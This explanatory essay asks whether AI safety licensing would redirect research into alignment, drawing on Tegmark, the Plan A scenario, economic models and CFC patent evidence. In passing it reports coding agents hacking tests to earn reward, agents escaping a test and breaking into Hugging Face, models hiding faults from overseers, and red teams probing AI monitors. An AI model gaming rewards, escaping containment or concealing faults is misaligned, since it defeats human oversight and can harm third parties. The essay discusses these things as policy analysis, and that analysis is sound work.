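# Would Regulation Requiring Safe AI Redirect Researchers into Alignment Progress?

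## The claim that safety rules would produce alignment research

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for the most capable systems. The companies that train those systems, called frontier developers, employ people to work on the problem but put most of their effort into making the systems more capable.

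Some advocates of regulation think a law could change that balance. If companies could not sell a system until they had shown it was safe, they would have to solve alignment to reach the market. They would have to find the missing methods or hire people who could, and the first to succeed would have the market to itself for a while. Nobody would need to persuade researchers that alignment matters, or know in advance which approach will work, because the profit motive that now drives the race for stronger models would drive the search for safe ones. Economists call the general mechanism induced innovation, in which a price, a market or a rule makes some kind of invention more profitable and more of it appears as a result.

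### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research is work on methods for producing, checking or explaining alignment. In 2026, much of it concerns training. Developers train coding agents by setting them tasks and rewarding success. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo points out that some of those tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. A model can still earn the reward by hacking the test and hard-coding the answer. Researchers look for such tasks, repair or delete them, retrain the model, and check whether it cheats less.

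Other researchers start from a finished model and look for what went wrong with it. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers could catch and fix misalignment even without solving alignment in general. One tool is interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is thinking. Researchers in a related field, AI control, assume that the model may be misaligned and try to stop it from doing damage anyway. They have other models monitor its actions while a red team, made up of people or AIs playing the attacker, tries to get something past the monitors. When the red team succeeds, the defenders learn where the monitoring fails.

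Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever anyone uses them for. The border between capabilities and alignment research is blurry. Cleaning up the coding tasks yields a model that cheats less and writes better code, so a company has commercial reasons to do it. Chatbots became usable through a technique in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. That technique was both alignment work and product development.

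In other cases, safety and commercial usefulness conflict. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text that people can read. Kokotajlo worries about designs in which a model passes its thoughts along as raw internal numbers instead, and supposes that these might be five times as efficient but break existing alignment techniques. A developer that kept the readable design would then give up that efficiency, an example of what Kokotajlo calls a safety tax. Regulation has most to add where safety requires this kind of sacrifice, because customers are unlikely to accept it.

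### Tegmark's licensing argument and Plan A

The fullest statement of the claim comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies now gain by rushing products out before their competitors, even when they mean well. In a debate in late 2025 with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark explained the remedy at length (The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). Legislators would specify the outcomes that society will not accept, such as a model that helps terrorists make a bioweapon or one that could overthrow the government. A company would then have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that the risk of its system causing those outcomes is acceptably small.

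The government would set safety standards and let companies choose how to meet them. In the transcript published by Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, Tegmark compares this with nuclear power, where, by Tegmark's account, a builder must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years but may choose any reactor design. Tegmark says that whoever meets the standards first "gets the big bucks." Tegmark guesses that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug makers spend on clinical trials, and attributes the difference to what the law makes profitable. Once safety work was profitable, safety researchers would gain status too, because companies would need them to launch products instead of seeing them as a source of delay.

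Tegmark repeated the prediction in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that once release requires proof of safety, companies "will put in a massive effort into making their things safer".

Tegmark expects that nobody could make a convincing safety case for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) under such a law, and would be content to wait twenty years for one. The law could therefore achieve part of what Tegmark wants, keeping a dangerous system off the market, even if alignment made no progress. The claim that the law would also produce the research needed to satisfy it is separate and more ambitious.

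Others have made versions of this claim. Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, argues that containing catastrophic risks requires technical invention beyond today's models, and that regulation has to create the incentive for it. The US congressman Sam Liccardo wants a federal agency to identify the industry's best safety practices and reward the safest developers with relief from liability. Some developer will always rank as the safest, even if its product is not very safe, so this approach gives companies less reason to invent something none of them has.

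*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, expresses a related hope. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents".

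The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments would trace nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that the other side may inspect. They would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and for up to ten years they would use AIs of that level, under heavy guard, to work on alignment and other problems. If alignment is still unsolved by then, they could keep waiting.

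AIs would do most of the work in this plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might plausibly succeed in a few years. The plan puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

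A licensing law changes what a company earns from safety. It could move thousands of researchers into alignment and still come too late. Plan A's ceiling on capability mostly works by holding capabilities research back so that alignment research can get ahead, at whatever pace it goes, so the plan could in principle succeed even if no researcher changed subject. The ceiling also affects incentives. Alexander expects that companies that can no longer win by racing will have no reason to give up readable reasoning.

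### Doubts about the claim

Market pressure may already be producing the alignment research that safety rules are supposed to produce. Will Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build alignment tools. In automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not at xAI. Ball similarly thinks that if credible people built a good test for catastrophic misalignment, companies would probably run it without a law. If they are right, a rule would add little research beyond what companies would have done anyway.

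Rinehart concedes that nothing guarantees the trend will hold for much more capable models. The Hugging Face break-in became public three months later. One incident does not overturn a trend in average scores, but it fits the suspicion that customers pay for the good behaviour they can see. Alignment includes conduct that nobody sees, and Kokotajlo worries most about a model clever enough to hide its faults until it no longer needs to. A law could help there, provided the regulator can detect faults that customers cannot.

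Nora Belrose raised a different objection in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Belrose argued that alignment research would stagnate during a pause, because researchers learn by repeatedly watching a model misbehave and correcting it, and a pause would confine them to models they could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they produced theory and toy experiments. Belrose judged that little of this work turned out to be useful and that some of it misled people.

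Later events support Belrose's point about needing stronger models, since researchers could hardly have used GPT-4 to study agents that hack their way out of a test. But the same agents make Belrose's optimism about the state of alignment look premature. The objection also applies much more to some rules than to others. A ban on selling stronger models still lets researchers study them in the lab, while a ban on training them takes away what alignment researchers study. Ball likewise told Tegmark that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Plan A avoids the worst of the problem by letting capability rise for years before it stops.

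Rules can also reward the wrong conduct. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, who expects some actors to evade any pause. Antra argues that a government gets little everyday use from hidden weapons of mass destruction, whereas a forbidden AI system would keep producing money and power in secret. Antra also thinks the mere threat of serious regulation would scatter computing hardware onto the grey market, and doubts that governments could regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. The conversation made the post's writer warier of a pause, but the post still supports preparing one in advance, with Plan A as the starting point.

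The conversation was casual and offers no data. The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify the same problem, and its estimates are much more reassuring. By Alexander's account, it estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Nobody has tried such a regime, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

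Ball's own worry about incentives is that a regulator with authority over such a general technology would attract demands unrelated to alignment, for example that a model must not put anyone out of work. Established interests would also use the approval process to block changes that threaten them. Companies would then direct their research at whatever the regulator asked about.

### The links between a law and a solved problem

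For a safety law to produce alignment, each of the following has to hold.

1. **The rule pays for alignment and not for something cheaper.** A company that can satisfy the experts with paperwork, or with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, will probably do that. Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that regulation should start with child safety, the politically winnable part, and add national security later. A first law of that kind would reward work on chatbots and suicide risk, which is worth having but some distance from keeping a superintelligence under control.
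2. **Companies respond with research.** They could also lobby, challenge the rule in court, move the product abroad or wait for a competitor to find the answer.
3. **Researchers move.** Somebody has to do the work, and people who have spent years learning to make models stronger may not want to leave that subject or may cost a great deal to tempt away.
4. **Their work is good.** Skill at one kind of problem may or may not carry over to another.
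5. **The results arrive in time.** Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A legislature can easily take that long to pass a law and write the detailed standards.
6. **Somebody can recognise success.** Ball's sharpest question to Tegmark was what a company could positively assert about the safety of a system that does almost everything. Aviation regulators do not ask for proof that an aeroplane will never crash. They ask whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, and nobody has a comparable parts list for a mind.

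The claim depends on all six conditions. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about a quarter (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In reality, each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and they are connected, since a regulator who can recognise alignment is much better placed to pay for it. Still, the arithmetic shows why one convincing part, usually the part about profit, is not enough reason to accept the whole claim.

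Moving money, people and computing power into alignment research (redirection) is different from producing better methods (progress). Tegmark's 1% measures effort, and a law that raised it to 10% would redirect a great deal of money even if nobody discovered anything. If Belrose is right, talented people worked on alignment before 2020 with little to show for it. Progress can also happen without redirection, when a small team already in the field has a good idea.

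Economists usually describe redirection with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. If pay for alignment research rises by 10% and the number of people doing it rises by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra money mostly raises the pay of people already in the field.

Showing that a law caused the change is harder, because the field might have grown anyway. The standard approach compares a treated group, which the law covers, with an untreated group, which it does not, before and after the law takes effect. Suppose covered firms go from 100 safety patents a year to 150, while similar firms outside the law go from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is

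(150 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20 patents a year,

because the other 30 would presumably have come without the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel had there been no law. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand.

This method is hard to apply to frontier AI. There are few frontier developers, all of them are growing fast, and a national law would cover most of them at once, leaving almost no untreated group. If alignment hiring doubled the year after a law passed, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase the law had caused. The better measurements come from industries where a rule or price change affected some firms and technologies but not others.

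## Economic models of how rules steer research

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He wanted to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively more expensive and inventors had worked on replacing it. Hicks called such inventions "induced", to distinguish them from "autonomous" inventions, which would have appeared regardless of changes in prices.

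Some induced inventions, meaning those prompted by a change in prices, are profitable only at the new prices. Others would have been profitable at the old prices too, but nobody looked for them until prices changed. An AI safety law could produce both kinds, since it in effect makes unsafe systems more expensive to sell. A developer that cleans up its training tasks to satisfy a regulator may find that its models also write better code, and would then continue the practice even if the law were repealed. A developer that stopped its models from using efficient but unreadable reasoning would probably allow it again after a repeal.

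What people invent depends on more than input prices, because no company pays for research it expects to fail, however expensive the input it would save. Later economists therefore compared what researchers can expect to earn from each line of work.

### How profit divides scientists between two technologies

In models of directed technical change, researchers choose which of several technologies to improve based on profit. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built one to study climate policy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Their model economy makes everything from two inputs, a clean one and a dirty one that damages the environment (renewable and fossil energy, say). Firms produce each input with workers and machines. The number of scientists is fixed, and at the start of each period every scientist chooses whether to work on machines for the clean input or the dirty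 one. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed proportion and holds a patent on it for one period.

Scientists go where they expect to earn more. The ratio of expected profits is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad),

where c stands for clean, d for dirty, and α for the share of income that goes to machines. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one third, which makes the exponent 1.5.

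The first term, η, is research productivity, the chance that a scientist's project succeeds. The price p of each input matters because a machine that makes a more expensive input earns more for its inventor. This favours the backward sector, whose output is more expensive. L is the number of workers who would use the machine, which determines the size of its market. A is existing knowledge, the quality of the machines that scientists start from. It favours the advanced sector, because a 10% improvement to a good machine adds more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

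Suppose projects succeed equally often in both sectors but clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution is 3, so a 1% rise in the relative price of the clean input cuts its relative use by 3%. If we ignore progress during the current period, the model's equations then determine the remaining terms.

| Term | Clean relative to dirty | Contribution to the ratio |
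|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | 1 | 1 |
| Price | 1.59 | 1.59^1.5 ≈ 2 |
| Market size | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Existing knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The product is 0.4, so a scientist expects to earn 40 cents in clean research for every dollar in dirty research. All scientists therefore work on dirty machines.

A government can change this choice with a tax of slightly over 60% on the profits from dirty machines, or a subsidy that multiplies clean profits by a little over 2.5. Acemoglu and colleagues model taxes and subsidies, but a standard could also work, by changing the size of the market. If a rule barred the dirty input from so many uses that the clean sector's workforce grew from 0.4 to 1.2 times the dirty sector's, and the other terms didn't change, the ratio would be 1 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.2, and every scientist would switch.

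The scientists would all switch at once, because the model assumes that switching costs them nothing. Nobody has to retrain, and a scientist who has spent twenty years on combustion engines is as likely to succeed with batteries as anyone else. If switching cost a scientist 30% of a period's earnings, nobody who looked only one period ahead would switch for the 20% advantage in the last example. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which scientists end up in one sector or the other regardless of profit. Subsidies then redirect nobody, and the government can avert disaster only with a carbon tax that rises forever.

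The model assumes, just as optimistically, that each technology improves in proportion to the number of scientists working on it. It can help predict whether a rule moves researchers, but not whether their work succeeds, because it assumes that redirecting them brings progress.

### Path dependence and the case for subsidies

Without intervention, the gap in the example widens. At the growth rate Acemoglu and colleagues use, dirty machines improve by about 10% every five years, while clean machines don't improve. Each improvement makes dirty research more attractive to the next generation of scientists. Economists call this path dependence, where an early lead attracts research that extends it, whatever caused the lead.

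The same process can run the other way, so a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect in this model. Once clean machines are slightly better than dirty ones, scientists keep improving them without help. With the numbers above, the government would have to start by raising clean profits by about 160% to attract a scientist who expects everyone else to keep working on dirty technology. Clean technology would pull ahead after eight five-year periods. If the government waited five years to begin, the opening subsidy would rise to about 195% and catching up would take nine periods, so clean technology would pull ahead ten years later. In one of the paper's own simulations, which assumes very easy substitution and gives future generations almost full weight, a ten-year delay does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

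These results hold only if the clean input is a good substitute for the dirty one. If the elasticity of substitution is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has switched to clean research, and the government has to intervene permanently.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a research subsidy as well as a carbon tax to correct two market failures. The tax makes polluters account for the damage they do now. The subsidy addresses a second problem, that scientists ignore the value of their discoveries to later scientists, who build on them after the patent expires. A government could use the tax alone, but it would have to set it high enough to correct both failures, which would cut today's output more than necessary. In one simulation, the initial carbon tax has to be 40 times higher without the subsidy.

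A licensing law for AI resembles the tax because it makes unsafe products unprofitable. If the reasoning carries over, a government would need a harsher licensing law if it didn't also fund alignment research. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that subsidies may fail if nobody can monitor how recipients use them, which is a real risk in AI, where alignment and capabilities research overlap.

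### Where AI safety departs from clean energy

Some choices in AI do fit the two-technology model. Readable and unreadable reasoning, for example, are rival designs that do the same job. If developers spend years improving the unreadable design, switching away from it will get harder, so an early rule will cost less than a late one. Kokotajlo guesses that unreadable reasoning might be five times as efficient. With that gap and the other numbers unchanged, research on the readable design would earn about 12 cents for every dollar earned by research on the unreadable one. Nobody has estimated those numbers for AI, but the argument about the direction of the effect is sound.

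Most alignment research instead makes the same product safer, as brakes do for a car, and customers still want the car to go faster. Acemoglu and colleagues sketch a variant of their model that is closer to this case, in which research on a single kind of machine can either raise its output or cut its pollution. Subsidies still redirect scientists, but they have to be permanent, because inventing more powerful machines stays profitable however clean the machines become. They also slow growth by taking scientists away from raising output. For AI, this means a temporary push would not keep researchers on safety after it ended, so Antra's doubt that governments could restrain AI training for more than three or four years matters a good deal.

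A strict licensing law could strengthen the incentive in another way. If developers may not sell any capability without matching safety, the two become complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is worth little without more of the other. When the inputs in the 2012 model are complements, scientists first work on whichever technology lags. Once it has caught up, the share of researchers in alignment is ηd/(ηc + ηd), where ηc and ηd are the success rates of alignment and capabilities projects. If alignment projects succeeded a quarter as often as capabilities projects, four fifths of researchers would work on alignment, because it would be the bottleneck. Capability would advance a fifth as fast as it would with everyone working on it. This is probably the best theoretical case for Tegmark's prediction, but it requires a law that makes capability worthless without safety. A law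 that lets companies get a licence by filing paperwork would not do that.

Competitors can also easily copy alignment results, because a method for keeping a model honest may reach them through a published paper or a departing employee. If the company that discovers the method captured only a quarter of its value, the ratio in the first example would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the subsidy would have to multiply profits by ten instead of two and a half. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms facing uncertain safety risks may rush to market to be first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. The same temptation to wait applies to the research a licence requires. But a discovery that spreads makes every developer's models safer. Compared with the basic model, fewer researchers would move into alignment but each success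 would improve safety more, which strengthens the case for public funding.

The hardest difference to deal with is that alignment may have no known route to a solution, whereas engineers in 2012 knew roughly how to make a better solar panel. Research productivity multiplies everything else in the profit ratio, so if alignment projects succeeded a tenth as often as capabilities projects, the ratio would drop from 0.4 to 0.04 and the subsidy would have to multiply profits by 25. If alignment projects never succeeded, no subsidy would be large enough. Nobody knows the true success rate, though the model assumes that scientists know their odds exactly. A company facing a strict law and poor odds might reasonably spend its money on lawyers instead of alignment research.

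The evidence on whether innovation follows incentives at all is more encouraging. The review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* reports ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices, though that evidence comes from industries where people broadly knew what to try.

### Deciding when to release a risky technology

Economists have begun to build models for AI itself. Several ask how a government should treat a technology whose harms nobody can yet measure.

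*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also assumes a fixed pool of scientists, who work on two competing designs, A and B. Each success raises a design's quality by one step. Firms in many industries then adopt whichever design suits them better. Either design may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it. If half the economy adopts design A and nothing goes wrong, the estimated chance that it is harmful might fall from 40% to 25%.

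Gans finds that a regulator may do better to concentrate scientists on the leading design than to put them on both designs so that society has a fallback. In the model, the harm is larger than the benefit of one step of quality but no larger than the benefit of two. A design that proves harmful is therefore not worth keeping after one step, but after a second its benefits are enough to justify keeping it despite the damage. More research on a risky technology can thus protect society against regretting it.

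This is a reasonable way to think about a technology that causes some pollution or puts some people out of work. It does not suit misalignment, because a more capable model can also do more damage, so the second step may raise the harm as much as the benefit. The learning process doesn't suit misalignment well either. Months without an accident are reassuring when harm appears in use, but a model that hides its faults would also go months without an accident.

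Gans also finds that liability, which makes developers pay for harm after it happens, often does better than banning a design in advance. A firm that expects to pay for harm considers the risk when choosing what to research and adopt, while a ban loses the benefits of a technology that may prove harmless.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the pace of adoption. Firms in many sectors decide when to replace an old technology with a new one that may cause damage, and society learns about the danger over time. The best path of adoption starts slowly and speeds up. The published version adds that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Without regulation, firms adopt inefficiently because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for the whole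 economy helps but is generally not enough to correct this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors could give the best outcome.

The case for waiting depends on how people learn about a technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives even if few firms use the technology. In Gans's model, it comes only from use, so nobody learns anything under a ban. Alignment researchers can learn in both ways, since they can study an AI model before its release as well as in use.

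Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, challenge Gans's favourable view of liability. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the public and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Liability can then fail to prevent a release that the public expects to do more harm than good, because the developer expects to pay for less damage. Suppose an AI system is worth $10 to each user, the public expects it to do $12 of damage per user to other people, and the developer expects $4. If the government charges for whatever damage occurs, the developer expects to pay $4 per user and releases the system. By the public's estimate, society loses $2 per user.

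A tax charged in advance can correct the final decision to release, but it may lead the developer to run too large a trial beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule gives the best result. The regulator either approves the system at once or orders a trial with a set number of users, then approves or withdraws the system after the trial. The developer's private beliefs no longer matter, because the regulator makes both decisions.

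This is the closest that formal economics comes to supporting Tegmark's licence, but the argument is about release. The trial reveals how dangerous the system is without making it safer, and nobody in the model does research to reduce the danger. The same is true of the models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman. These models give reasons to keep a dangerous product off the market, which is the less ambitious half of Tegmark's argument. The trial also has to produce accurate information, which it would not do if the system behaved well only until the trial ended.

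### Safety floors, audits, fines and subsidies

In two further economic models, companies can choose to invest in safety. Both divide the work between a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and companies that adapt it for particular uses. Rules often treat the builder and the adapters differently, and it matters which of them a rule binds.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, set up a game with one company of each kind, a developer and a specialist. The regulator announces minimum safety levels. The two companies agree how to divide future revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest case, if the developer brings safety to b₀, the specialist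 raises it to b₁ and they split revenue equally, their profits are

developer: ½b₁ − b₀²

specialist: ½b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. Although the product already exceeds that level, the law lets the developer contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the law, contributing nothing would not have worked for the developer, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and both companies would have had a worse product.

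| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The single floor of 0.49 and the paired floors of 0.50 and 1.00 are Laufer and colleagues' own examples. The floor of 0.38, which lowers safety by almost a quarter, follows from the same formulas. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the game, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share revenue.

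The last row shows the opposite result. With suitable floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so. The law makes that promise binding. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

A first AI law aimed only at companies that build chatbots on other developers' models could have this problem, because those developers could leave the cost of compliance to the chatbot companies. A frontier developer that sells its own chatbot would bear that cost itself.

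*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a richer model and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In the model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money. The provider and the firms can both reduce accidents by collecting more safety training data. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level either changes nothing, because companies already exceed it, or raises investment in safety.

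Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and omitting both competition between downstream firms and the details of bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so a developer can cut corners without losing its share. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and then negotiates its fee, and customers will pay less for a model that leaves them more work to do. Which result applies to a real law therefore depends partly on whether commercial contracts set payment before or after the investment.

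Tsoy compares the main tools a regulator might use:

- **Audits** of the provider or the firms raise safety investment without needing public money for the investment itself. If the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market or firms may give up using AI.
- **Fines** make each accident more expensive. Companies respond by investing more, but they earn less from AI and may adopt it more slowly.
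- **Subsidies** raise both safety investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. They work best when they go to whoever is doing the additional safety work. A subsidy to the provider can also correct a particular failure, which is that downstream firms would collectively gain from paying it to invest more but negotiate with it one at a time.

The formula for the firms' investment can be used to estimate the size of the response. Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, and that firms are doing the additional work. A fine that doubles the cost of accidents then raises total safety investment by about 41% (a factor of √2) and reduces accidents by about 29%. A subsidy that halves the cost of collecting data has the same effects.

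These are useful predictions about toxic or incompetent chatbots. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that audits work perfectly. Laufer and colleagues likewise treat safety as a quantity that anyone can measure and buy. For problems that more data will fix, more spending brings more progress, so a rule that raises spending will also raise progress. Neither model covers a company that spends ten times as much on alignment and makes no progress.

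### Races between developers and the division of computing power

Competition gives frontier developers another reason to neglect safety, even when everyone understands the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this result to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that winning destroys everybody. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed.

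In a large enough market, firms race to AGI even though each expects reaching it to leave them worse off. If one firm slowed down alone, the danger would remain and a rival would get there first. Merging firms, restricting their resources or helping them make binding commitments can sometimes improve the outcome. A safety law might do the same by slowing all competitors equally. That would change how existing resources are divided, which is easier than drawing new people into the field.

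Successful alignment research would not necessarily end a race between AI firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold rises over time, and whenever the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that are level with each other will both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, but they race if they are further above it. Racing remains possible even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance. A law that sped up alignment research might therefore also have to limit how fast firms advance, particularly if it came late.

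Li Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where the resources for more safety research should come from. In Gan's model, a regulator divides one developer's computing power among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers, with starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Safety research does the most good early because it builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger.

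In the main scenario, the regulator may take away services worth 11.5% of what customers would have received during those 18 months. Shifting the computing power this frees to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. More than half the risk remains in both cases. Gan describes these figures as the results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, and they also assume that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge.

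The regulator could take the computing power from capabilities research instead. In the model, halving that share slows progress by only about 29%, because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power. The better source depends on how much customers gain when the research is finished. If the freed computers can serve them at once, customers lose more from delay and should give up some service now. Otherwise, capabilities research should give up some of its computing power. Taking from capabilities research is also better when research already uses a large enough share. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds it better to take from capabilities research even if customers could use every freed chip.

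In Gan's simulations, a rule that fixed the safety share in advance would have little downside unless safety research also made models more capable. It often does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots usable. Inspectors can count chips and tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, but they would find it much harder to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research. A company that had to devote a fifth of its computers to safety could begin by relabelling work it was already doing.

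## How ozone, car-exhaust and vaccine rules affected research

Economic models predict where researchers would go by assuming that they follow profit closely. To see what researchers actually do, economists have studied industries where governments changed the rewards for invention. The closest precedents for an AI safety licence are technology-forcing rules, which require performance that no available product yet achieves.

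### The Montreal Protocol and the search for CFC substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic and cheap, and for decades manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans by 1978, at little cost because pump sprays did the same job. Some manufacturers began looking for replacements for other uses, but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of further regulation.

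In 1987 high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty led to new research. The Review of Economics and Statistics published the study in 2025.

Dugoua counted the US patents and scientific articles mentioning each of 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua then used difference-in-differences to compare these counts with those for 28 hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with many similar uses and no connection to ozone. These 28 were the pollutants whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987.

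From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison chemicals did, a rise of almost 400% from its pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500%, from about two a year. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, two to three years after countries signed the treaty.

These figures count some inventions more than once, because 40% of the patents mention several of the molecules. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and used the synthetic control method to compare them with a weighted average of other chemicals. The weights are chosen so that the average matches the substitutes' record before the treaty. If the average also shows what would have happened to the substitutes without the treaty, any later gap between the two is the treaty's effect.

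Dugoua fitted the blend to data up to 1985. From 1988, the substitutes had an average of 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year than the blend, increases of about 135% and 180%. To test whether this was chance, Dugoua repeated the exercise for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had covered it, and the real gap was larger than most of the gaps this produced. The lower estimates are probably safer because they count each document once, and they still mean that research on CFC substitutes more than doubled.

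### Whether the substitutes already existed

A rival account holds that the technology came before the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. On this view, DuPont backed regulation because it already had something to sell, and governments could agree to phase out CFCs because a solution was close.

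Dugoua's answer relies on the timing of the patents. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, before a competitor did. Instead, monthly patent counts rose gradually. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because companies had to test new solvents and coolants with the customers who would use them. DuPont and its rival Allied probably had a head start, since within weeks of the signing they filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But they filed most of their patents after 1989.

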